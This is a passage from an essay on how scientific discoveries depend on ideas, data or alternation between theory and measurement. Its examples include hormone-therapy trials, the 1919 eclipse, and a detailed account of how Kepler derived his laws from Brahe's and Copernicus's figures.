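Doctors met this problem with hormone therapy after menopause. In 2000, researchers on the Nurses' Health Study reported that current hormone users had 39 per cent less coronary heart disease than women who had never used hormones. The researchers had followed about 70,000 American women for up to twenty years and had adjusted for age, smoking and other known risks. Many doctors believed the hormones protected the heart.

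The Women's Health Initiative tested this by assigning 16,608 women at random to oestrogen plus progestin or to a placebo. The organisers stopped the trial in 2002, after following the women for an average of 5.2 years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. The women on hormones had 29 per cent more coronary heart disease, or about 37 cases per 10,000 women a year against 30. The margin of error ran from a 2 per cent increase to a 63 per cent increase, so the trial was much stronger evidence against a large benefit than for any precise amount of harm. A companion trial of oestrogen alone found no clear effect on heart disease.

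One explanation is that women who chose hormones were already healthier or better off in ways the adjustments missed. Another is timing, since the women in the trial were 63 on average and many were well past the menopause, whereas nurses who took hormones had usually started near it. The original analysis also compared women currently taking hormones with women who never had, so it could miss heart attacks that came soon after a woman started.

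In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' records as if they came from a trial, comparing women who had just started hormones with similar women who had not. The apparent benefit almost vanished. Women who started hormones had 4 per cent less heart disease over the whole period and 42 per cent more in the first two years, though both estimates were uncertain. The researchers concluded that differences in timing and length of follow-up could explain most of the disagreement with the actual trial.

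This weakens the usual conclusion that only an experiment could have corrected the error. A better method could have extracted much of a better answer from the old records. However, Hernán's team knew the trial's result before they began. Without that result, few people would have had a strong reason to choose their analysis over the one that found a large benefit.

### When passive records do reveal causes

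Sometimes circumstances set up much of an experiment. In 1854 two companies supplied water to the same districts of south London, often to neighbouring houses. One drew its water from a sewage-polluted stretch of the Thames, while the other had recently moved its intake upstream. The physician John Snow found 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among the first company's customers and 37 among the second's. Nobody had assigned the houses for a study, but neighbours were otherwise so alike that the water was by far the most likely cause. Even here, the existing death records were not enough, and Snow had to find out which company supplied the houses where people had died.

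Such *natural experiments* fail if the groups differ in some other way that matters. If the first company had served mainly poorer and more crowded homes, Snow's comparison would have been much weaker. Natural experiments are also available only where circumstances happened to vary the factor being studied.

Added assumptions can help too, especially when the records cover more than two quantities. For example, a garden sprinkler that runs on a timer is uncorrelated with rain, but both are correlated with wet grass. If wet grass caused rain, rain would be correlated with everything else connected to wet grass, including the sprinkler. Since it is not, we can conclude from the records, without an experiment, that wet grass does not cause rain. Results like the one by Spirtes and colleagues extend this reasoning to many variables.

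The argument assumes that real influences always leave a correlation, but two influences can cancel each other out. In a house with a good thermostat, the boiler burns more fuel on cold days and the rooms stay at 20 degrees all winter. An analyst who made this assumption would find no correlation between the boiler's output and the indoor temperature, and would conclude that the boiler does not heat the house. The analyst could discover the mistake by switching the boiler off for one night.

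## The view that theory and measurement must alternate

The third view is that scientists need a theory to know which measurement is worth making, and need the measurement to find out what is wrong with the theory. The analyst in the house with the thermostat, for example, would switch the boiler off for a night only after suspecting that the thermostat was masking the boiler's effect. People who hold this view think most useful measurements come about this way. If they are right, neither smarter people nor better instruments would get very far without the other.

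### Kuhn on measurement

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher best known for his book on scientific revolutions, set out part of this view in a 1961 paper, *The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science*. According to Fisher's summary in *Kuhn and Measurement*, Kuhn found in research journals that scientists often cannot get numbers that compare well with a theory until they know what numbers to expect. Textbooks leave a different impression, that scientists collect numbers and then find theories to fit them.

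Kuhn joked that the fifth law of thermodynamics is that "no experiment gives quite the expected numerical result". Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, quote his example of a pendulum. The simplest theory treats the bob as a point hanging from a weightless thread in a vacuum, but a real thread has weight and stretches, air slows the swing, and the bob has a size. A solid ball 5 centimetres across on a one-metre pendulum swings about one part in 8,000 more slowly than a point would, so a clock built on the simple theory would lose about eleven seconds a day. An experimenter needs theory to work out how much of the mismatch each of these causes explains, and whatever they leave unexplained is the residual.

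How large a discrepancy between theory and measurement scientists will tolerate depends on the field. Kuhn noted that spectroscopists expected agreement in the first six or eight digits, while people calculating the brightness of stars were often content to be within a factor of ten. He thought most discrepancies disappear on closer inspection, because the instrument was faulty or an approximation was too crude. A few survive every attempt to remove them and can overturn a theory, but nobody can identify these by their size alone.

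Some of this work needs no new experiment. In 1907 Edward Rosa and Noah Dorsey reported a speed of light of 299,710 kilometres per second, give or take 30. In 1929 Raymond Birge applied better corrections to their result and got 299,790, close to the modern value of 299,792. The old measurement was much better than Rosa and Dorsey knew, and showing this required a better understanding of the apparatus.

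### Closing the loop

Smith gives the most detailed history of theory and measurement alternating. Astronomers traced a discrepancy between calculation and observation to its cause, then included that cause in the next calculation, which Smith calls "closing the loop". They included a cause only if it had other effects they could check. From the 1690s to the 1990s, they always knew of some discrepancy, except for about three decades from 1788.

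The Moon's motion is an example. In 1919 Ernest Brown published a theory of it. He calculated more than 1,400 of its terms from gravity and added one more only to fit the observations. Without that term, the Moon strayed from its calculated position by up to 15 arcseconds, in a cycle of about 225 years. Either some unknown force was acting on the Moon or the Earth was turning unevenly. Astronomers measured time by the Earth's rotation, so uneven turning would make the Moon seem to run ahead or fall behind.

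These explanations have different consequences for other bodies. The Moon moves about 0.55 arcseconds across the sky each second, so an error of 15 arcseconds would mean the clock was 27 seconds out. In 27 seconds Mercury moves nearly 5 arcseconds along its orbit and the Sun appears to move about 1. If the clock was wrong, both should show the Moon's wave on a smaller scale, whereas a force on the Moon would not be expected to produce the same wave in Mercury. In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones compared the records and found the matching waves. Astronomers stopped using the Earth's rotation as their standard of time in 1950, and atomic clocks later confirmed that the rotation fluctuates.

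Spencer Jones relied on observations going back to the seventeenth century. The records of Mercury already contained the evidence, but looking for it was hopeless until Brown's calculation isolated the wave and so gave its size and shape. The next measurement in the loop can therefore be an old one, if the archive is broad enough to contain it.

The study of the Earth's interior went less well. Geologists and astronomers tried for two centuries to work out how density varies with depth from the planet's shape and surface gravity. But many different arrangements of rock and metal produce the same shape and surface gravity, as Georg Kreisel proved in 1948. More precise gravity readings could not have removed this ambiguity. Scientists resolved it with a new kind of data, measurements of the waves that earthquakes send through the planet.

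Smith is wary of extending his account to other sciences. According to Stan and Smeenk, in *Theory, Evidence, Data*, he insists that someone must first reconstruct each field's history. Astronomers had an unusually exact theory and unusually few disturbances, so a general claim that science works by closing loops goes beyond the evidence he has gathered.

### Why the choice of measurement matters

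Suppose a lamp comes on once a dial passes some point between 0 and 1, and the aim is to find that point. Each test consists of setting the dial and seeing whether the lamp is lit. The best first setting is 0.5. If the lamp stays dark, the threshold lies in the upper half and the next setting should be 0.75, and so on. Like the questions about the hidden key, each test halves what is left, so ten tests reduce the interval to:

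1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024

Now suppose that somebody else picked the settings at random. With n settings, the average gap between neighbours is 1/(n + 1), so it takes about a thousand to get gaps of similar size. Even this flatters the random settings slightly. A threshold is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one, and the gap that contains it has an average width of:

2/(n + 2)

Matching the ten chosen tests therefore takes about 2,000 random ones, and ten random tests leave an interval of about a sixth of the dial. Most random tests are wasted because they land where the answer is already known. Once the threshold is confined to a five-hundredth of the dial, only one random setting in 500 can narrow that range further.

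The advantage grows with the precision required. Twenty chosen tests locate the threshold to about one part in a million, while random testing would need about two million tests to do the same. Errors in the readings do not reduce the advantage much. If one reading in ten were wrong, the experimenter could take seven readings at each setting and go with the majority. A ten-step search would then take seventy readings and have about a 97 per cent chance of getting every step right.

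The efficient method depends on the theory that there is a single threshold. Suppose the lamp lights only between 0.62 and 0.63. The experimenter would try 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, find the lamp dark every time, and conclude that the threshold was close to 1. Of a thousand random settings, about ten would fall in the narrow band, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 23,000. People who choose their measurements well learn faster if their assumptions are roughly right, but a haphazard record protects better against wrong assumptions.

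A very large passive record can also make up for not being able to choose the settings. Readings at a million random settings locate a single threshold about as well as readings at nineteen chosen ones, and a modern instrument can easily record a million readings. This works if the readings cover the region that matters, their errors are independent, and the rival explanations predict different readings.

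When one of these conditions fails, a larger dataset does not help. If nobody turned the dial past 0.4 and the threshold is at 0.7, a billion readings will not reveal it. Planck's formula of 1899 failed for this reason. If the markings on the dial are off by 0.01, every reading shares the error and averaging does not remove it. Simon Newcomb, who calculated the standard tables of the planets in the 1890s, used 62,000 observations of the four inner ones. He still found a discrepancy in the orbit of Venus, three times the probable error, that disappeared when Raynor Duncombe recalculated the orbit in the 1950s. Duncombe suspected large systematic errors in the older observations. Where two explanations predict identical readings, as with the density of the Earth's interior, more readings of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

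### The eclipse of 1919

Einstein's final equations of 1915 implied that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds. If light has weight but space is not curved, it would bend by half that, 0.87 arcseconds, which astronomers called the Newtonian prediction. It was also possible that light did not bend at all. Stars that appear this close to the Sun are visible only during a total eclipse.

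Astronomers had been photographing eclipses for decades, so the obvious first step was to check the existing photographs. *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, 2020) reports that several observatories examined old photographs or sent expeditions to the eclipses of 1912, 1914 and 1918, and that none published a result. Measuring how much the Sun bends starlight requires a second photograph of the same stars, taken at night with the same telescope when the Sun has moved to another part of the sky. Someone photographing the Sun's outer atmosphere would have had no reason to take one.

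Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, saw that the eclipse of 29 May 1919 would be exceptionally good because it would last a long time and the Sun would be in front of the Hyades, a cluster with many bright stars. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson took two telescopes to Sobral in Brazil, while Arthur Eddington and Edwin Cottingham took one to the island of Principe, off West Africa. The astronomers used the theory to target their observations, deciding when to look, which stars to photograph and what to compare them with.

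The shifts they were after measured around a hundredth of a millimetre on the photographic plates. A small change in the telescope could produce shifts of that size too, so the astronomers fitted an equation of this form to each star:

Dx = ax + by + c + αEx

Here x and y are the star's position on the plate, and Dx is its shift along one axis. The constants a, b and c allow for changes of scale, orientation and centring. Ex is the pattern of shifts expected from the bending of light, and α is the amount of bending at the Sun's edge. A second equation covers the other axis. The method works because a change of scale moves stars more the further they are from the centre, whereas gravity moves them more the nearer they are to the Sun. Seven stars give fourteen equations for seven unknowns.

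| Telescope | Plates used | Bending at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 7 | 1.98 ± 0.18 |
| Principe, astrograph | 2 | 1.61 ± 0.45 |
| Sobral, astrograph | 16 | 0.93 or 1.52 |

The margins are one standard deviation. The 4-inch result is 1.3 standard deviations from Einstein's prediction and about six from the Newtonian one. Clouds spoiled most of the plates at Principe, and the two good ones supported Einstein's prediction only weakly. The second Sobral telescope, an astrograph (designed for photographing star positions), had gone out of focus during the eclipse, probably because the Sun had heated its mirror. The astronomers set aside its plates, which gave 0.93 arcseconds if the scale had also changed and 1.52 if the images were merely distorted.

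In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that this choice showed bias. They thought the rejected plates deserved about as much weight as those from Principe, and accused Eddington of suppressing them. Later writers repeated the charge in stronger terms. But according to *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019), Dyson, who did not share Eddington's enthusiasm for the theory, made the decision in consultation with Davidson. Davidson had operated the telescope and had judged it untrustworthy before anyone analysed the plates. *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007) also finds no grounds for thinking personal bias distorted the analysis.

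Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody also found a mistake in the 1980 argument. Earman and Glymour had given the rejected result an uncertainty of 0.48 arcseconds, which was only the scatter among its plates. An error shared by all the plates, such as one caused by a warped mirror, does not show up as scatter. Even at the weight Earman and Glymour gave them, including the rejected plates only moves the weighted average from 1.93 ± 0.17 to 1.82 ± 0.16, which is closer to Einstein's figure. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody call these averages indicative, since the calculation assumes no large shared errors. Reanalysis has otherwise supported the published results. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) reports that remeasuring the good Sobral plates gave almost the same bending with errors 40 per cent smaller.

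The accusation does describe a real danger in alternating between theory and measurement. If people use a theory to decide which data to trust, the data they keep will tend to agree with it. Davidson avoided this by judging the telescope by its blurred images, not by the result it gave. Dyson wanted more evidence, and accepted that no hidden error had spoiled the 1919 results only after another expedition found similar bending of starlight at the eclipse of September 1922.

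### Where the three views disagree

If a lack of ideas usually holds up new theories, the wait between data and theory should often be long, and a much better reasoner should be able to find several successive theories in one archive. If a lack of measurements usually holds them up, theories should follow soon after new instruments, and it should matter little whether the people using the instruments had a theory in mind. If theory and measurement must alternate, the decisive measurements should mostly be ones that somebody made or looked up because of an earlier theory. A reasoner with a fixed dataset should also make quick progress at first, then get stuck on a remaining discrepancy that several explanations fit equally well.

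General relativity fits two of these descriptions. In 1859, Urbain Le Verrier announced the discrepancy in Mercury's motion, which Einstein explained 56 years later, and Einstein proposed his theory without waiting for anyone to test it. This is what one would expect if physicists had lacked ideas rather than data, though much of the mathematics and physics Einstein used did not exist in 1859. Astronomers had to design a measurement around his prediction for the bending of light and the Newtonian one to choose between them.

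The views also lead to different advice for someone stuck with an unexplained residual. Those who think ideas are missing would recommend studying the existing records further, while those who think measurements are missing would recommend building a more powerful instrument. Those who believe in alternation would recommend first working out where the surviving explanations disagree most, then checking whether anyone has already measured there.

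## Whether Brahe's records were enough for Kepler's laws

Kepler found three laws of planetary motion:

1. A planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. (An ellipse is a curve on which the distances to two fixed points, the foci, always add up to the same total.)
2. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves fastest when it is nearest the Sun.
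3. The square of a planet's period, the time it takes to go round the Sun, is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun.

Kepler derived his first two laws from Brahe's observations and published them in 1609 in *Astronomia Nova* (New Astronomy), a book about the orbit of Mars. The third law, published in 1619, links quantities that Nicolaus Copernicus had printed in 1543, three years before Brahe was born, so it needs a separate test.

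### What Brahe recorded

Brahe, a Danish nobleman, observed from the island of Hven between 1576 and 1597. His workshop built large sighting instruments without telescopes, and from 1585 he and his assistants used them on about 85 nights a year. Earlier astronomers' positions were accurate to about ten arcminutes. According to Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 18*, a post on a mathematics blog, Brahe's were rarely off by more than four and often accurate to one. His best positions were for the stars. *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years* (2017) puts the error at about 2 arcminutes for his catalogue and half an arcminute for nine standard stars. Kuhn put the accuracy of his planetary positions at about 4 arcminutes, while Kepler trusted them to about 2.

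Brahe's raw records were more accurate than his published catalogue. *Three editions of the Star Catalogue of Tycho Brahe* (2010) reports historian Dennis Rawlins's finding that errors above 6 arcminutes usually came from Brahe's calculations, not his measurements.

Brahe also observed each planet throughout its orbit, whereas earlier astronomers had observed mainly at the moments they thought informative, based on their theories. The historian Bruce Stephenson, quoted in the same blog post, thinks Brahe's less directed observations became useful when Kepler began to ask questions that nobody had thought of before.

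### A circle that gave the right directions

Kepler joined Brahe near Prague in 1600, and Brahe assigned him to study Mars. The existing tables sometimes gave badly wrong positions for the planet. In August 1593, they were off by close to 5 degrees, ten times the Moon's apparent width (Gingerich, 2011, *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it*).

An observer on Earth sees only the direction of Mars, which depends on where both planets are. About every 780 days, the Earth passes between the Sun and Mars. At this moment, called *opposition*, Mars lies in the same direction from the Earth as from the Sun, so the Earth's position no longer matters. Kepler calculated twelve oppositions from observations made near those times. He also found that astronomers had been projecting Mars onto the plane of the Earth's orbit incorrectly, which introduced errors of up to 7 arcminutes, according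 to the website Kepler's Discovery.

He then fitted a traditional kind of model, which he later called his *vicarious* (substitute) *hypothesis*. In this model, Mars moves on a circle with the Sun to one side of the centre. On the other side is the *equant*, a point from which Mars would appear to move at a constant rate. Ptolemy, the Greek astronomer whose methods were still in use, had put the centre of such circles exactly halfway between the two points. Kepler instead calculated the centre's position from the observations.

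The model has four unknowns: the distances from the centre to the Sun and to the equant, the direction of the line through all three, and the time when Mars is furthest from the Sun. Four oppositions are enough to fix them, but Kepler had no way to solve for them directly. He guessed the direction and the time, calculated the four resulting positions of Mars, and checked whether they lay on a circle centred on that line. If not, he adjusted the guesses and started again. He wrote that he had done this at least seventy times.

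Kepler's model placed the Sun 0.11332 from the centre of the circle, taking the radius as 1, and the equant 0.07232 from the centre on the other side. George Smith's lecture notes, *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), report that the model's average error was about 50 arcseconds on the eight oppositions Kepler had not used to fit it. The largest error was 2 arcminutes 12 arcseconds, so the model was about as accurate as the observations.

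The model was still wrong, because it put Mars at the wrong distances. Mars's orbit tilts by nearly two degrees, so we usually see the planet at a small angle above or below the plane of the Earth's orbit. The closer Mars is to us, the larger this angle looks. Kepler used these angles to calculate how far Mars was from the Sun, and found that the centre of the circle had to be between 0.08000 and 0.09943 from the Sun. Sightings of Mars away from opposition agreed. Ptolemy's method would put the centre midway between the Sun and the equant, at 0.09282. This was inside the range, so it gave better distances than Kepler's placing.

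### The error of eight arcminutes

When Kepler moved the centre to the midpoint, the distances improved but the directions were now wrong by up to 8 arcminutes. A short calculation shows why. Let e be the *eccentricity*, the distance from the Sun to the centre as a fraction of the radius (for an ellipse, of half its length). Let M be the angle Mars would have covered since its closest approach to the Sun if it had moved at a constant rate. For a planet that obeys Kepler's first two laws, the direction from the Sun is, to a good approximation:

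θ = M + 2e sin M + (5/4)e² sin 2M

For a circle with its centre at the midpoint it is:

θ = M + 2e sin M + e² sin 2M

The two differ by (1/4)e² sin 2M. Mars's eccentricity is about 0.093, so the difference reaches 0.0022 radians, or about 7.4 arcminutes, roughly 45 degrees from perihelion or aphelion. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* explains the success of the vicarious hypothesis in the same way. The sin 2M terms match if the Sun is placed 5/4 of e from the centre, which is 0.116 for Mars. Kepler had found 0.113 by trial.

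Kepler pointed out that Ptolemy claimed an accuracy of only ten arcminutes. With records of that quality, the circle centred on the midpoint would have fitted both the distances and the directions, and Kepler would have had no reason to look further. *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* similarly notes that the older observations could show effects proportional to the eccentricity e, but hardly those proportional to e². Averaging could have helped in principle, but nobody had a long enough series of readings.

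According to *Kepler's "Vicarious Hypothesis"*, from Kepler's Discovery, Kepler thanked God for Brahe and wrote that these eight minutes alone would lead to "the reformation of all of astronomy". Kepler was also lucky to be working on Mars, because the same formula gives an error of about 2 arcminutes for Jupiter, less than 3 for Saturn and a few arcseconds at most for Venus. Mercury's orbit is more eccentric than that of Mars, but Mercury is hard to observe because it stays close to the Sun. If Brahe had assigned Kepler Jupiter, his records would probably not have been good enough.

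### Measuring the Earth's orbit from Mars

Since every sighting was made from the Earth, an error in the Earth's position would spoil the calculated position of Mars. Kepler checked the Earth's orbit by using Mars as a landmark. Mars returns to the same point in its orbit every 687 days, when the Earth is about 43 days short of completing its second orbit. Two sightings 687 days apart therefore show Mars in the same place from two different points on the Earth's orbit.

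For each sighting Kepler knew the direction of Mars from the Sun (from the vicarious hypothesis), the direction of the Earth from the Sun (from Brahe's theory of the Sun's motion) and the direction of Mars from the Earth (from Brahe's observation). These give the angles of a triangle, and hence:

(Earth to Sun) / (Mars to Sun) = sin(angle at Mars) / sin(angle at Earth)

Three such sightings give three points on the Earth's orbit, enough to draw a circle and find its centre. Brahe had placed the Sun 0.03584 of the orbit's radius from the centre and assumed that the Earth moved around the centre at a constant speed. Kepler's triangles gave distances from about 0.015 to 0.025. He settled on 0.018, about half of Brahe's figure, which meant that the Earth speeds up near the Sun as other planets do.

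Kepler's value of 0.018 for the eccentricity of the Earth's orbit was close to the modern value of about 0.017, but his triangulation had not ruled out other values. He chose 0.018 partly because he expected the Earth to behave like the other planets. He could triangulate only because Brahe had recorded Mars away from opposition, and often enough to provide sightings separated by whole Martian years.

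### From the area law to an oval

Kepler believed that the Sun pushes the planets around their orbits with a force that weakens with distance. He therefore assumed that a planet's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun, which makes the time it spends on a short piece of its orbit proportional to that distance. To find the time for a longer stretch, he divided the orbit into one-degree pieces and added up the distances. This was so tedious that he replaced the sum with the area swept out by the line from the Sun to the planet.

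Kepler knew that the replacement was not strictly valid, but for the Earth it agreed with Brahe's solar theory to within 34 arcseconds, which was good enough to use. The replacement turned out to be the exact law, while the rule it replaced is exact only at the points of the orbit nearest to and farthest from the Sun.

For Mars on a circular orbit, the area law gave errors of +8 arcminutes 21 arcseconds and −8 arcminutes 1 arcsecond, again about 45 degrees from the ends of the orbit. The calculated motion was too fast near the ends and too slow along the sides. If time is proportional to area, narrowing the orbit corrects this, because the planet has less area to sweep out along the sides.

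Distances from Mars to the Sun, calculated from the same kind of triangles as before, also suggested a narrower orbit. *Mars' Orbit is Not a Circle*, from Kepler's Discovery, gives three of them, with the average distance from the Earth to the Sun set at 100,000. The circle required 166,605, 163,883 and 148,539, but the triangles gave 166,225, 163,100 and 147,750, so in all three cases Mars was closer to the Sun than the circle allowed. Kepler at first thought he had made a mistake, and he was slow to give up the circle.

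Kepler then tried to work out what physical process would produce an oval, and arrived at an egg shape that was broader at the end near the Sun. He could not calculate areas inside an egg, so he approximated them using an ellipse of almost the same shape. This ellipse was too narrow and gave errors of about −8 and +7½ arcminutes, nearly the reverse of those for the circle. In July 1603 he wrote to David Fabricius, a pastor and amateur astronomer, that if only the orbit were a perfect ellipse, the work of Archimedes and Apollonius would be enough to solve it. He was already calculating with an ellipse but did not yet believe that Mars followed one.

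| Model of Mars's motion | Largest errors in direction from the Sun |
|---|---|
| Vicarious hypothesis | about 2′ (but wrong distances) |
| Circle with its centre at the midpoint, and an equant | about 8′ |
| Circle with the area law | +8′21″ and −8′1″ |
| Narrow ellipse with the area law | −8′ and +7½′ |

### How the ellipse came in

The errors of the circle and the narrow ellipse were nearly equal and opposite, so the right orbit had to lie about halfway between them. The narrow ellipse fell short of the circle's width by 858 parts in 100,000, and half of that is 429. An ellipse with Mars's eccentricity has almost exactly this shape:

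width / length = √(1 − e²) = √(1 − 0.093²) ≈ 0.9957

Mars's orbit is about 0.43 per cent narrower than it is long. In a drawing ten centimetres long, the width would be less than half a millimetre shorter than the length, while the Sun would be nearly five millimetres from the centre. Astronomers had known for centuries that orbits are off-centre, but the narrowing is small enough to explain why none of them had noticed it.

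Kepler noticed that 1.00429 was the secant of an angle in his diagram. This led him to a rule for the distance between Mars and the Sun:

distance = r(1 + e cos x)

Here r is the radius of the circle and x is an angle at its centre, measured from the end furthest from the Sun. The rule does not specify where to put the planet at that distance. Kepler first put it on the line drawn from the centre at angle x, which produced a curve that bulged like puffed-out cheeks. He then put it on a line at right angles to the long axis and got an exact ellipse. MacTutor's *Kepler's Planetary Laws* stresses that he proved this geometrically, so he did more than pick a familiar curve and check that it fitted.

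Kepler tested the ellipse and the area law on 28 of Brahe's sightings, made around seven oppositions up to 1595. The average error was under 3 arcminutes and the largest was under 6. These errors are in Mars's direction as seen from the Earth, and near opposition an error in its position looks at least twice as large from the Earth as from the Sun. The old tables had been wrong by degrees rather than arcminutes. Kepler's earlier corrections accounted for most of the improvement, and the ellipse removed only the last few arcminutes of error.

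It is less clear that Brahe's observations were enough to rule out rivals to the ellipse. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008), the puffy-cheeked curve also fits the observations, and Kepler rejected it because of a mistake in his reasoning. Fabricius later proposed a combination of circular motions that produced an ellipse almost indistinguishable from Kepler's. Voelkel (2001), in *The Composition of Kepler's Astronomia nova*, reports that Kepler attacked this model viciously and broke off their correspondence. Kepler had been arguing that only physical reasoning could lead to the right orbit, and Fabricius had come very close with traditional methods.

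The argument for the ellipse also depends on the area law, which Kepler had introduced as a shortcut, and much of the evidence for the area law was that it worked well with the ellipse. The lecture notes *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* defend him by treating the area law as a working hypothesis, since it gave a definite answer when no other assumption had, and he could check that answer against other measurements. The notes still conclude that the book fell far short of settling the true orbit. Newton later said that Kepler had only guessed that the orbit was an ellipse.

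*Lambert's problem in orbital dynamics* (2025) suggests that the limits of Brahe's data helped Kepler. The measurements were accurate enough to rule out a circular orbit for Mars but too coarse to show how other planets disturb it, and those disturbances might have misled him. This is a fair point, and it means that more accurate records could have been harder to use. The paper goes too far when it adds that Kepler had no guiding principle, because his ideas about the Sun guided nearly every step of his work.

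### What historians have corrected

Kepler's *Astronomia Nova* reads like an honest record of research, including wrong turns and complaints about the arithmetic. Boccaletti (2001), in *From the Epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's Ellipse*, compares it to a diary and quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought it the greatest piece of inductive reasoning anyone had yet carried out.

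Kepler's manuscripts show that he was already correcting the Earth's orbit in 1600, before he had finished the vicarious hypothesis, but *Astronomia nova* puts the vicarious hypothesis first. Voelkel calls the book's narrative a "rhetorical pseudohistory" and explains it by the opposition Kepler faced. Brahe's heirs had the right to censor work based on the observations, and other astronomers told Kepler to keep physics out of astronomy. Kepler therefore arranged the story so that he seemed to turn to physics only after the traditional methods had failed.

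William Donahue, who translated the book into English, found a more serious problem in 1988. Kepler presented a table of results as if he had calculated them by triangulation, when he had derived them from the ellipse. Kepler's Discovery quotes Donahue's conclusion that triangulation was too imprecise to determine the orbit and served Kepler "only as a guide to his theorizing".

Kepler's figures support Donahue. Triangulation put the sides of the orbit about 800 units inside the circle, with an error that Kepler estimated at 100 to 200. The correct ellipse would be about 660 units inside and the narrow one about 1,300. Triangulation could therefore rule out the circle and the narrow ellipse, but not the many ovals between roughly 600 and 1,000 units inside.

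### What Kepler's physics contributed

Kepler used his physics to work out which of Brahe's records to look at. In 1596, before he had met Brahe, he was already arguing that the Sun moves the planets. Copernicus and Brahe had measured planetary orbits from the centre of the Earth's orbit, an empty point near the Sun. Kepler thought an empty point could not move anything, so he measured from the Sun itself. Brahe objected that his own theory already agreed well with the oppositions. Kepler replied that errors in distance don't show up at opposition, and calculated that the two reference points would give positions more than a degree apart for some sightings away from opposition.

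It also gave Kepler a reason to expect the Earth to speed up near the Sun, and to replace the equant with a rule about distance. He fully accepted the ellipse only when he could explain it. He imagined that each planet contains magnetic fibres that always point the same way, so the Sun attracts the planet on one half of its orbit and repels it on the other.

Nearly all of this physics was wrong. Planets do not need a push to keep moving, and magnetism does not shape their orbits. It also delayed Kepler, since the egg-shaped orbit came from the same kind of reasoning. But Brahe's records contained only directions, and Kepler could not turn them into an orbit without assuming something about how planets move. His assumptions were close enough to the truth where it mattered, especially in making the Sun the source of the motion.

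Christian Longomontanus, Brahe's chief assistant, shows how much Kepler's search for a physical cause mattered. He had the same observations, and his model of Mars was nearly equivalent to a vicarious hypothesis with the best possible proportions. But he did not look for a physical cause himself, begged Kepler to stop, and never found the ellipse.

### How fixed the records were

Kepler could almost certainly have found both laws without observing anything himself, so for him Brahe's records were very nearly a fixed dataset. The four oppositions he used to fix the vicarious hypothesis were Brahe's, and so were the 28 sightings he used to test the ellipse. Kepler did observe the last two of the twelve oppositions, those of 1602 and 1604, after Brahe's death in 1601. *From Kepler to Newton* (2021), which describes a program that rediscovered the laws from Kepler's table of Mars positions, calls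 the data mostly Brahe's and partly collected or refined by Kepler. One part of that refining, correcting for the bending of light in the atmosphere, took him almost a year.

Brahe made his observations with specific aims. One was to test Ptolemy's system, in which Mars is always farther from the Earth than the Sun is. In both Copernicus's system and Brahe's own, Mars is closer than the Sun at opposition. Gingerich describes how Brahe planned to measure Mars's position soon after sunset and again before sunrise. By then the Earth's rotation would have moved the observer to a different viewpoint or, if the Earth stands still, the sky would have turned by the same amount. Either way, a nearby planet should shift slightly against the stars between the two measurements.

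Brahe's attempt to detect the parallax of Mars could not have worked, because that parallax never exceeds about 24 arcseconds, which was too small for his instruments. Moesgaard explains in *Refraction in Tycho Brahe's Small Universe* that Brahe accepted the traditional figure of 3 arcminutes for the Sun's parallax, which is actually about 9 arcseconds, and so expected a larger one for Mars. The attempt still required careful sightings of Mars near opposition, which Kepler later needed for a different purpose.

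The last of the 28 sightings dates from 1595, and Kepler reached the ellipse about ten years later, in 1605. He had access to the data for only half of that time, and spent much of it calculating by hand. The precise measurements needed for the first two laws had been missing for centuries, and Kepler found the laws soon after the measurements were made. Longomontanus's failure shows that the measurements alone were not enough.

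### Testing the third law on Copernicus's figures

The third law needs only the planets' periods and their relative distances from the Sun. Astronomers had long known the periods well. In Copernicus's system, the distances can be worked out from how the planets appear to move as the Earth orbits the Sun, and his 1543 book gave values for them. Copernicus noticed that more distant planets take longer to orbit, but according to Voelkel he never quantified this relationship.

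Kepler first tried in 1596. He reasoned that a distant planet takes longer both because it has further to go and because the Sun's force on it is weaker. He concluded that the distance grows by half as large a proportion as the period. If an inner planet has period p₁ and its outer neighbour p₂, then:

inner distance / outer distance = 2p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

The third law gives a different ratio:

inner distance / outer distance = (p₁ / p₂)^(2/3)

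The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography lists the ratios from Copernicus beside the ones Kepler calculated. The periods Kepler used can be worked back from his results, which makes it possible to add what the third law would have given:

| Planets | From Copernicus | Kepler's rule of 1596 | Third law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter / Saturn | 0.572 | 0.574 | 0.545 |
| Mars / Jupiter | 0.290 | 0.274 | 0.293 |
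| Earth / Mars | 0.658 | 0.694 | 0.656 |
| Venus / Earth | 0.719 | 0.762 | 0.723 |
| Mercury / Venus | 0.500 | 0.563 | 0.535 |

The third law differs from Copernicus's ratios by just under 3 per cent on average, and Kepler's rule differs from them by 6 per cent. Taken together, Copernicus's figures for the six planets from Mercury to Saturn imply that the period grows as the distance to the power 1.48, compared with 1.5 in the law. The law is least accurate for two pairs of planets, Jupiter and Saturn, and Mercury and Venus. Those errors came from the old distances, because the modern ratios for the two pairs, 0.545 and 0.535, match the law.

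Anyone with Copernicus's book could have found the third law approximately, using only squares and cubes, which the ancient Greeks knew. By this measure, astronomers had the data 76 years before Kepler published the law and lacked only the idea. For most of that time few people were looking, because most astronomers treated Copernicus's system as a way of calculating and did not ask what moved the planets. Kepler did ask, but his reasoning about the Sun's force led him to publish a different rule. Its results were close enough to satisfy him, and he went more than twenty years without finding the correct formula, although it fitted his figures better.

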